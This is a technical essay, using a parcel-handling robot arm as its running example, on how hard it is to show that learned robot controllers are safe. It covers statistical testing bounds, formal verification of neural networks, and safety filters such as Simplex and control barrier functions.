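Suppose the parcel arm has handled n approaches by the worker without a failure. If each approach fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

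p ≈ 3/n.

If the true probability of failure on demand (pfd) were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record over n demands would be less than 5%. Engineers therefore call 3/n a 95% upper bound. The 99% upper bound, derived the same way, is 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both bounds for software that responds to demands and for software that runs continuously.

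| Pfd to be shown | Clean approaches needed (95%) | Time at the parcel station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | a day and a half |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 working days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 60 years |

Fifteen days without a failure are compatible with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, which means 50 hazardous events a year at 50,000 approaches. A full year without a failure lowers the bound only to 6 in 100,000, or three hazardous events in the following year. In general, a period without failures rules out, at 95% confidence, more than about three failures in the next period of equal length.

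A single failure increases the number of trials needed. After one failure in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so a depot that sees one failure in 3,000 approaches can claim only a rate below about 1 in 630. The depot can't discard the failure and restart the count, so to get back to 1 in 1,000 with the same policy, it needs about 4,700 approaches in total, with no further failures.

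Robot-learning papers use far fewer trials than this. The 150 runs behind each success rate in LIBERO-Safety would support a bound of 2% if none had included a hazardous event, and the 200 runs of the largest test in the SafeVLA re-run would support 1.5%. At the parcel arm, those bounds would allow 1,000 and 750 hazardous events a year. Hazardous events did occur in the actual runs, and the measured rates are imprecise. If 15 of 150 independent runs end in a collision, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 16%. Trial counts of this size are adequate for comparing training methods, which is the papers' purpose, but they are hundreds or thousands of times too small for a claim about a worker's safety over a year.

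### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft engineers work to much stricter targets, which for flight-critical control systems can be one failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation.

Butler and Finelli of NASA described this problem in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails once in ten billion hours on average, so one copy would have to be tested for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

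Butler and Finelli then examined two apparent shortcuts. The first, reliability-growth models, track how the failure rate falls as programmers find and remove bugs, and extend the trend into the future. They fitted such a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed, generously, that it would continue perfectly. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail. The second, testing faster than real time, helps most for slow systems. But even for a system that takes one input a minute, with tests running a thousand times faster than normal use and a somewhat less strict target, finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years. They also rejected the idea that separately written programs would fail independently.

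Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives their result that a system that has run for t hours without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. The chance of surviving a further s hours is then t/(t + s), which equals one half when s = t. Ten years without failure at the parcel station would therefore give about a 50% chance of another ten.

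Their argument concerns what anyone can know about software's reliability before it has been in use for a very long time; the software may still be extremely reliable. Testing works for moderate reliability targets. Littlewood notes that engineers tested the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, on the scale needed for 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 46,000 failure-free demands.

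Debugging has diminishing returns too. Littlewood cites data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing the frequent faults leaves many of these rare ones in place. Unusual scenes may pose a similar problem for a learned policy, since developers can retrain it only on failures they have seen, and thousands of odd situations have yet to occur.

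Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

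### Simulation, prior evidence and large fleets

All of these calculations treat the system as a black box and assume that its trials are a random sample of ordinary use. Engineers can improve on them if they know something about how the system works or the conditions in which it will be used.

Rare-event simulation concentrates the trials on dangerous situations. Suppose the worker stumbles towards the arm in one approach in 10,000. In 30,000 ordinary approaches, the depot would see about three stumbles. A simulator can produce 30,000 stumbles directly, and if the arm handles all of them safely, its pfd during a stumble is at most 1 in 10,000. Stumbles then contribute at most

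1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

to the overall pfd. Computers can also simply run more hours than anyone could in 1993. With 10,000 simulated copies at ten times real speed, three billion hours would take about three and a half years, though running a large VLA that often would be very expensive.

The bound for stumbles is reliable only as far as the estimate of how often they happen is accurate and the simulated stumbles resemble real ones. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not fully capture physical contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour, all of which matter when somebody falls towards a moving arm. The calculation also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

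Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with what engineers knew before the test. Ladkin and Littlewood point to work that combines an operating record with evidence that a program contains no faults. In a simple version, an engineer assigns probability θ to the system having no dangerous fault. If there is a fault, the engineer assumes whichever probability of failure on demand makes the next failure most likely after n demands without failure. With θ = 50%, the chance that the system fails on the next demand is at most about 0.28/n, or 1 in 11,000 after 3,000 demands without failure. With θ = 1%, the limit is about 2.6/n, or 1 in 1,100.

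Most of the gain therefore comes from θ. A value of 50% may be cautious for a short program that experts have checked line by line or even proved correct, but it's hard to justify for a network with billions of parameters that still causes collisions in benchmark tests. The method works well when there is strong prior evidence, which is rare for a learned policy.

Large fleets collect trials quickly. A thousand parcel stations with the same policy would handle 50 million approaches a year, and a year without a failure would support an upper bound of 6 in 100 million on the failure rate per approach. But a thousand workers would have to rely on the policy before that evidence existed.

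Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, probably has the largest record for a driver built mostly on learned components. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) at Waymo found that over 56.7 million miles, its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with human drivers. The company has since reported more than 100 million miles. Although this evidence comes from the company itself, it is much stronger than the evidence for any robot arm, and it shows that fleets can overcome part of the objection from 1993. But this kind of evidence works best for fairly common events. Even 100 million miles without a death would support an upper bound no lower than 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human average in Kalra and Paddock's report. The record also covers the whole vehicle, including its several kinds of sensor and its fallback systems,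 so it does not measure what the learned part would do alone.

### When use differs from the trials

The 3/n rule assumes that future demands come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar, because a rare input can account for most of the risk.

Suppose the parcel arm fails in 1% of approaches by someone in a reflective jacket and never fails otherwise. During testing, one approach in 1,000 involves such a jacket, so the pfd is 1 in 100,000. The arm has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a failure. If it does, the depot concludes, correctly, that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. If the depot then makes reflective jackets compulsory, the pfd rises to 1 in 100, which means 500 hazardous events a year.

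Engineers call this distribution shift. Measured examples are less extreme but show the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in their simulated rooms, the safety-trained policy's mean cost for picking up an object rose from 0.4 to 1.8, while different lighting raised it only to 0.7. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on a table, π0.5's collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3% but its success rate hardly changed, so measuring success alone would have missed the increase in collisions.

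It is also hard to know in advance which changes matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A programmer can at least search source code for such a dependency, but even the developer of a learned policy may not know that it recognises people partly by the colour of their sleeves.

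A clean record can also change the demands, because after months without an incident the worker may reach in sooner than he did during the trials.

Deliberately altering an image or instruction can sharply lower a policy's measured safety. In a separate LIBERO-Safety test, where models judged instructions without moving a robot, RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful requests but only 20% of those where the danger was hidden in the context.

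The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the arm swings too fast past a worker who is looking the other way, the approach goes into the log as a success unless a separate sensor measures speed and distance. If the depot detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### When the policy changes

A record of 30,000 clean approaches is evidence only about the policy that produced it. Developers often retrain learned policies to handle new kinds of parcel or to correct a failure, and retraining can change how the policy responds to scenes unrelated to the reason for retraining.

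Littlewood considered the same problem for ordinary programs, where a repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. He therefore considers it conservative to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free use since the last repair. This caution seems more justified for a neural network, because retraining may change millions of parameters at once, while a programmer can usually identify which lines of code a repair changed.

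If the depot installs a new version every month, each version handles about 4,200 approaches before it is replaced. The best 95% bound the station can reach on its own is then about 1 in 1,400, however many years it runs without an accident. A thousand stations running the same version could together reach about 1 in 1.4 million, but only at the end of the month, when that version is about to be replaced.

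Treating every update as entirely new may be too strict. If twenty versions in a row have worked well, the twenty-first probably will too, and developers can rerun old tests on it before release. But a run of good versions shows how the team usually performs, and a single update could still make the policy unsafe. It is similarly unclear how much Waymo's miles show about any one version of its software, since the company kept changing the software while the cars accumulated them. Freezing the policy would keep its record relevant, but would leave known faults unfixed.

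## Why proofs about neural-network controllers are hard

Where testing would take too long, an engineer can try to prove a worst-case guarantee instead. For a neural-network controller, the engineer has to determine two things. One is which outputs the network alone can produce over a whole region of inputs, for example whether it commands less than a quarter of a metre a second for every position of the worker's hand within 80 centimetres of the gripper. The other is where the arm, the parcels and the worker can end up over time when the controller runs in a closed loop from a given set of starting states.

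### The linear case

Both questions are easy to answer when the controller and the system it controls are linear. Suppose x is the gripper's distance from its target, in metres, and the controller moves the gripper by −0.5x at each step. The next distance is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so each step halves the distance. A gripper that starts within one metre of its target is therefore within 1/1,024 of a metre, or about a millimetre, after ten steps.

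With several variables, such as the angle and speed of each joint, a linear system has the form xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where A and B are matrices of fixed numbers and u is the action. A linear controller sets uₜ = Kxₜ, which gives

xₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)xₜ.

When the robot's dynamics and controller are both linear, every step multiplies the state by the same matrix, A + BK. This matrix turns a box of starting states into a slanted box, which a program can follow exactly by tracking its centre and one edge per variable. It is just as easy to check whether the state shrinks towards zero in the long run. This happens from every start if and only if all eigenvalues of the matrix (roughly, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state in certain directions) have a magnitude below one. A laptop can compute the eigenvalues for a hundred variables in well under a second.

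### Two cases for every unit

No single matrix describes a neural network. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged (relu(z) = max(0, z)). If the sign of every unit's input were known, the network would reduce to one linear formula. But over a region of network inputs, that sign can vary for many units. Each of these units splits the problem in two, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ linear cases.

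Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of such a network is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but every known algorithm for finding one, or proving that none exists, takes exponential time on the hardest networks.

Their test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 networks that take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, that many trials would support an upper bound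 of only 2 in a million on the probability of failure per encounter.

Three hundred units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The Reluplex algorithm avoids checking most of them. It starts from a trial assignment of values, repairs units whose input and output don't match, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it several times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the others.

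The team proved for 42 networks that they never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. There were two properties of this kind, and each took less than eight hours to prove. Proving a property about distant, slow aircraft took four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the attempt ran out of time on the remaining four. The algorithm also found an input for which one network's output violates a rule about when its advice may change. All these results concern what a network advises at one moment, not where the aircraft goes afterwards.

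### Closed loops without a time limit

In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that no algorithm, however long it runs, can decide for every closed loop with a neural-network controller whether the loop ever reaches a bad state.

Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another instruction if a counter is zero. They built a network that carries out one instruction. Its three inputs are the current instruction number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their next values. The loop feeds the outputs back as inputs, so it runs the whole program. Reaching the stop instruction counts as reaching a bad state. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop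 reaches a bad state could therefore decide whether any two-counter machine stops, which no algorithm can do.

The result holds for ReLU networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It also holds with one hidden layer if the network may have more inputs and outputs. The loop has a single starting state, and the plant (the system under control) copies the network's output into the next state. The theorem assumes no limit on the number of steps. If the number of steps is fixed and the plant is piecewise linear, an engineer can unroll the loop into one long network and check that. But unrolling one minute of the parcel arm's operation, at ten steps a second, would turn 300 ReLUs into 180,000.

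The theorem doesn't rule out a proof for one particular loop, which is what an engineer needs. The machine's counters can also grow without limit, whereas a robot arm's joints have end stops. More practically, the paper shows that for a class of simple plants, including models of adaptive cruise control, a step-by-step search will eventually find any bad state the loop can reach. But if the loop is safe, the search may never end, so it may never confirm that safety for the engineer.

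### Grids

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method behind the value function V(x) in Fisac and colleagues' drone experiments, can handle nonlinear motion and worst-case disturbances. In its standard form, a program lays a grid over all possible states and calculates the smallest future safety margin at each point, updating each value from its neighbours until the values stop changing. Some safety filters use these values to determine when to intervene.

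The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, it has 10,000 points for two variables and 100 million for four. An arm with six joints has 12 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid has 10²⁴ points. At four bytes each, they would fill four trillion terabytes, and this model does not yet include workers or parcels. Ten points per variable would need only four terabytes, but neighbouring points on a joint that turns full circle would be 36 degrees apart. Turning the joint that far moves a gripper one metre away by more than 60 centimetres.

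A neural network can approximate V without a grid, but someone then has to verify that network too or accept a probabilistic bound on its errors.

### Bounds that grow

Most verifiers approximate the set of states that a loop can reach with a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the simpler set includes no dangerous state, the loop is safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may never reach the dangerous states in that set.

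A small example shows how far such a set can be from the truth. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let y = relu(x) − relu(x), which is always 0. Interval arithmetic records only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity, so it puts relu(x) in [0, 1] both times. It then subtracts the two as if they could vary independently:

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

If the result is fed back so that the next state is x + y, the true state never changes, but the bound on it grows to ±2 after one step, ±4 after two and ±1,024 after ten. If x were the gripper's position in metres, the bound after ten steps would include positions a kilometre away, even though the gripper had never moved.

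Better methods keep track of how each quantity depends on x. On [−1, 1], relu(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line x, so

x + relu(x) − relu(x) ≤ x + (x + 1)/2 − x = (x + 1)/2 ≤ 1.

The same argument, with 0 as the lower line, gives a lower bound of −1. The bound is now exact and stays at ±1 however many steps the loop takes. This works only if the calculation treats x + y as a single expression. Bounding y on its own with lines of this kind gives ±½ at best, and adding that to x gives ±1.5, which grows to about ±58 after ten steps.

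*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the same principle to whole control systems. Its tool, CLIPPER, combines the network and the physics in one calculation, so a bound at step 20 can still refer to the state at step 0. By default, CLIPPER draws a new box around the states at every step, which is faster, and switches to the linked bounds where the boxes are too loose. It also divides sets of states into smaller pieces to tighten the bounds.

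Upright boxes fit loosely around a set of states that rotates. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide. Turning each new box and boxing it again makes the error compound, so after ten turns the box is 32 times as wide as the square, which has not grown. The team thinks this is probably why CORA, a tool that uses slanted shapes, beat CLIPPER on vehicles that steer.

One comparison tested six tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The required property was true in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six. The two largest systems among those six have six state variables each. A car with adaptive cruise control took half a second to verify over 50 steps, and a controller for a body's orientation took 3.5 seconds over 30 steps. None of the tools could verify a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables over 50 steps. They also failed on a docking spacecraft with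 only four, so the number of variables isn't the only difficulty. The comparison used discrete-time versions of the problems, and results for continuous motion may differ. The parcel arm takes ten steps a second, so 50 steps would cover five seconds of its work.

### Certificates that remove time from the question

Another approach is to find a Lyapunov function, which proves that the loop settles at its target, however long that takes, without following the loop through time. The function V assigns each state a number, similar to stored energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step until the state reaches the target. For the linear gripper, V(x) = x² works because the next value, (0.5x)² = x²/4, is smaller unless x is already zero.

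A barrier certificate does the same for safety. It is a function B that is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every dangerous one. If B is at least zero now, it must also be at least zero after the next step. A loop with such a function can never reach danger. The engineer only has to check single steps, but must check them at every state in the region. This doesn't contradict the undecidability theorem, because no method finds a certificate for every safe loop.

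There is no known general method for finding V or B for nonlinear systems, so researchers train a neural network to be the function. Training penalises violations at sampled states, which makes violations rare but doesn't rule them out. A verifier then has to prove that the conditions hold at all the states in between. According to *Hyperlyve* (2026), a paper on certifying Lyapunov functions for ReLU networks, a complete check often requires too much computation for complex systems with many state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports much faster checks on six simulated systems with disturbances, but notes that the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually make verification impractical.

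### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The leading verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute linear bounds over the whole region. If those are too loose, they split the region, or split on the sign of one ReLU's input, and bound each part separately. In the example above, splitting at x = 0 shows that y = 0 everywhere, because both ReLUs equal x on one side and 0 on the other. The verifiers stop when they have proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one. Graphics processors can work on many parts in parallel.

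Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on a common set of problems. A tool solves a problem if it proves the property or finds a counterexample. On ACAS Xu, each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a property and a network. Three tools solved all 186, which shows how much faster verifiers have become since 2017. The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

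| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Solved | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov certificates for a drone model | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 68 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 |
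| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 18 |

A VLA with 3 billion parameters is at the lower end of the usual range, but it is still more than 20 times the size of VGG-16, about 40,000 times the size of the vision transformers, and about 750,000 times the size of the largest safety certificate.

VGG-16 is less comparable to a VLA than their parameter counts alone suggest. The 18 properties specified for VGG-16 all concern small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Most ReLU inputs stay on the same side of zero under such small changes, so a verifier has few cases to split. A safety certificate has to hold over the whole region of states in which the robot operates. This is much harder to prove, and tools can do it only for tiny networks.

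The vision transformers are a more relevant comparison, because most VLAs use the same architecture. These have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them so that verifiers could handle them. The property allows each colour value in a picture to change by at most one level out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but some may be wrong. The benchmark leaves out pictures for which an attack had found a counterexample, so it would rarely expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems in the competition. α,β-CROWN also gave one incorrect result, and any verifier is a complicated program that may contain bugs.

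The Lyapunov certificates have a different limitation. To simplify the problem, their designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the network, and extending them to the drone would require a bound on the difference between the network's predictions and the drone's actual motion.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One classifier in the competition was trained to withstand changes of up to eight colour levels. It labels 57% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct under such changes for 35%.

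### No formula for a person

Even with a verifier fast enough for a VLA, the depot could not prove that the arm moves slowly whenever the camera image shows a person within reach. The verifier would need a formula for exactly the images that show this. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it in place of the network. It would have to cover people who are bent over, half hidden behind a box, or visible only as a single glove at the edge of the frame.

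Researchers therefore prove other properties, usually that the network's answer stays the same when a particular picture changes slightly. One competition problem from indoor robotics covers small camera movements, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 cases. But the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, and the arm's vibration would probably move a camera further. Such a proof also covers only pictures close to the chosen one. If the network overlooks the worker in that picture, the verifier may prove that it also overlooks him in the pictures close to it.

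ACAS Xu largely avoids the problem because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that most progress in verification has been on controllers with a few such inputs. To analyze a control loop that includes a camera, a verifier also needs a model of the image the camera would produce in each state of the world. The paper trains a neural network as that model.

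A competition problem about an aircraft taxiing on the ground uses a similar approach. An image generator draws the camera's view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two other numbers that stand for everything else that can change in the scene. Several tools proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the remaining one. The proofs cover only views that the generator can draw, so if it can't draw a wet taxiway, they don't apply to one. For the parcel station, a generator would have to be able to draw every sleeve, shadow and torn box that the camera might see.

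*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) removes camera images from the property to be proved. A large network interprets the scene and sends a short list of bounded numbers to a small module, which chooses the action. The small module also receives direct readings from safety sensors. The verifier then has to prove only that the module never selects a prohibited action when those readings lie in a stated region. At the parcel station, the property could be that the arm moves slowly whenever a laser scanner measures less than 80 centimetres to the nearest object. This property is precise, and the network it describes is small enough to be manageable. The guarantee still depends on the scanner, which may not detect a hand behind a carton, and it covers the module's choice at one moment, not the arm's later motion.

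Even a property that is easy to write down can be the wrong one. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" ever received the worst of the five scores when the other aircraft was distant and slow, and found that it did in 35 networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the team later learned that this behaviour was acceptable. The solver had worked correctly, but only people who knew the system could say whether the networks or the property needed to change.

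### Contact and new versions

A proof also needs an accurate model of physical contact, which a faster solver wouldn't supply. When the gripper closes on a parcel, each point of contact can be open, sticking or slipping. With ten points, that makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations at each step, in addition to the cases inside the network. Better algorithms may handle those, but the model also needs values for the friction of damp cardboard, the stiffness of a half-empty bag and the weight of whatever is inside. If the ranges for these values are wide, the reachable states soon include a dropped or swinging box, but narrow ranges leave out some parcels.

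A proof, like a test record, applies only to one version of the network. Re-verifying a small network after a change is much quicker than retesting it, but the new version may fail the check, and a certificate trained for the old policy may not be valid for the new one.

A network's behaviour can change slightly even when its parameters stay the same. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the robot's computer rounds at every operation, and a different processor or software library may round differently. Ladner and colleagues had to use one fixed software version and hardware setup to judge counterexamples, because these can change a result that is very close to a limit. The robot can change as well. If it had a worn brake, a heavier gripper or a misaligned camera, the verifier would return the same proof, because its model would still describe the old robot.

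## Safety filters and backup controllers

An engineer who cannot prove what a neural network will do can still control which of its actions reach the motors. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes or replaces it if it would take the robot out of its safe set, the states from which some available control can always keep it out of danger. The safety proof covers the filter, the robot and often a simple backup controller. Because it does not depend on the policy, it holds for any policy, regardless of size, and remains valid after retraining.

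### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for controllers that are too complex to verify. An untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified backup controller can take over. A switching rule determines which one is in control at every step. Phan, Grosu and colleagues use a neural network as the untrusted controller in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

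At the parcel station, the backup could simply brake as hard as possible, but that only works if it takes over early enough. The states from which it can still keep the arm safe form the recoverable region, R. An engineer has to prove two things about R:

- R contains no dangerous state.
- If the arm is in R and the backup acts, the arm is still in R at the next step.

The switching rule accepts the policy's action only if it leaves the arm in R at the next step. Otherwise the backup acts.

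An arm that starts in R never leaves it. Suppose the arm is in R at step t. If the rule accepts the policy's action, the arm is still in R at step t + 1, because the rule accepts only actions that keep it there. If the rule rejects the action, the backup acts instead and also keeps the arm in R. Since the arm is in R at step 0, by induction it is in R at every later step. R contains no dangerous state, so the arm never reaches one.

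This induction assumes nothing about the policy, so the proposals could come from a VLA, a random number generator or somebody trying to cause a collision. To give a worst-case guarantee when disturbances such as a slipping box can affect the next state, the rule has to check that the arm stays in R under every disturbance in the stated set W.

The rule also has to predict the next state, and Phan and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A program can simulate one step, or compute all the states the system could reach within one step. A cruder method shrinks R by the furthest the state can move in one step and hands control to the backup as soon as the system leaves the smaller region. This needs hardly any computing, but the backup will sometimes take over unnecessarily.

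### How fast the arm may approach an obstacle

Suppose the arm moves straight towards a fixed obstacle one metre away and can brake at 3 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/(2 × 3) metres to stop. It can stop in time if v²/6 ≤ 1, so its speed limit is √6, or about 2.45 m/s.

If a real arm's camera, computer and brakes take 0.1 seconds to react, the arm travels another 0.1v metres before it starts braking. The camera may also place the obstacle up to 0.2 metres too far away, so the arm may have only 0.8 metres to stop.

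| What the proof allows for | Condition | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only | v²/6 ≤ 1 | 2.45 m/s |
| Braking and 0.1 s of delay | 0.1v + v²/6 ≤ 1 | 2.17 m/s |
| Braking, delay and 0.2 m of distance error | 0.1v + v²/6 ≤ 0.8 | 1.91 m/s |

All three proofs are correct, but each guarantees safety only while the arm meets the proof's assumptions. If the proof ignores a delay of 0.1 seconds, an arm travelling at 2.45 m/s hits the obstacle at 1.21 m/s. If the proof allows for the delay but not for the distance error, an arm travelling at 2.17 m/s can hit it at 1.10 m/s.

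Even the third proof leaves things out. A heavy parcel might reduce the braking from 3 to 2 m/s², and an arm moving at 1.91 m/s would then hit the obstacle at about 1.10 m/s. If the filter checks only ten times a second, each accepted action runs for 0.1 seconds before the next check. Allowing for this extra delay lowers the speed limit to 1.67 m/s, even with braking at 3 m/s². The proof also assumes that the obstacle stays still. From 1.91 m/s the arm takes 0.74 seconds to stop, and a worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.18 metres in that time.

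### Control barrier functions

A switching rule leaves the policy alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function (CBF) lets a filter correct an action by degrees. It is a function h(x) of the state x that is at least zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts only actions u that satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so it may not fall at all. Even if every action uses the full allowance, h only shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

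If the policy's action breaks the inequality, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that doesn't:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

Suppose h is the gripper's distance from a fixed box, u is its velocity, and α is 10 per second, as in *VLSA*. Three centimetres from the box, the gripper may approach at no more than 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 m/s. If the policy asks for 0.5 m/s towards the box and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Actions that already meet the limit pass through unchanged. In *VLSA*, solving this problem took 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

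The example assumes that the gripper reaches any commanded velocity instantly. To follow the limit v = αh exactly, the arm has to decelerate at αv. At 1 m/s, that is 10 m/s², more than three times what the brakes in the earlier example can deliver. The engineer can choose a smaller α, or include the braking distance in the barrier function by setting h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle and a is the braking deceleration. Then h is at least zero exactly when the arm can still stop in time.

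The hard part is finding a suitable h. At every state in the safe set, the motors must be able to carry out at least one action that satisfies the inequality. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, build h from a map of the occupied space by solving Poisson's equation. The solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and varies smoothly through the free space, where it is positive, like the steady temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls stay at zero degrees. Their filter sets the joint velocities and assumes that the arm's own controller follows them closely, so it has the same weakness as the gripper example if the arm can't slow down fast enough.

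### Reachability and predictive filters

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Fisac and colleagues used to protect their drone, computes a suitable function from a model of the robot. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, and let f(s, a) be the next state after action a. The value function satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

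The value V(s) of a state is therefore the smaller of its present margin and the best margin the robot can maintain from then on. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, because from any other state the robot will reach danger whatever it does. A filter can leave the policy in control until V falls to a small threshold and then switch to the action that maximises V, or it can use V as a barrier function and correct actions gradually. The drawback is again that computing V takes a lot of computation for a robot with many joints.

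At each step, a predictive filter searches for a plan that starts with the policy's action, stays within the limits and ends in a safe state, so it doesn't need the whole safe set in advance. For the parcel arm at 1.91 m/s, that plan could be the proposed action followed by seven steps of braking. If the search fails, the filter carries out the rest of the last plan it found. The proof is again by induction, since every accepted action comes with a complete way to stop. The drawbacks are that the filter must run a new search at every step and that the plan's safety depends on how accurately the filter forecasts where people will be while the plan runs.

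### Filters on vision-language-action models

These methods need the positions and shapes of obstacles, but a VLA works from camera images and doesn't output a list of obstacles. Filters for VLAs therefore add a separate perception stage. Most of the experiments use SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark from *VLSA*. Each of its 16 manipulation tasks has two versions, one with an obstacle near the object to be picked up and one with an obstacle directly in the arm's path. A full test runs each of these 32 scenarios 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs.

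In *VLSA*, a vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object the arm is most likely to hit. A detector and two depth cameras locate it. The program then fits an ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper, and a control barrier function keeps the two apart. Wilkinson and colleagues instead protect points all over the arm and on whatever it is holding.

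In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one of the VLA's attention heads (a part of the network that weighs which image regions matter) reliably picks out the object the policy is reaching for. Their filter uses this head to identify the target, treats everything else on the table as an obstacle, and updates the positions at every step. They added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO; each crosses part of the scene in 1.5 seconds and then stops.

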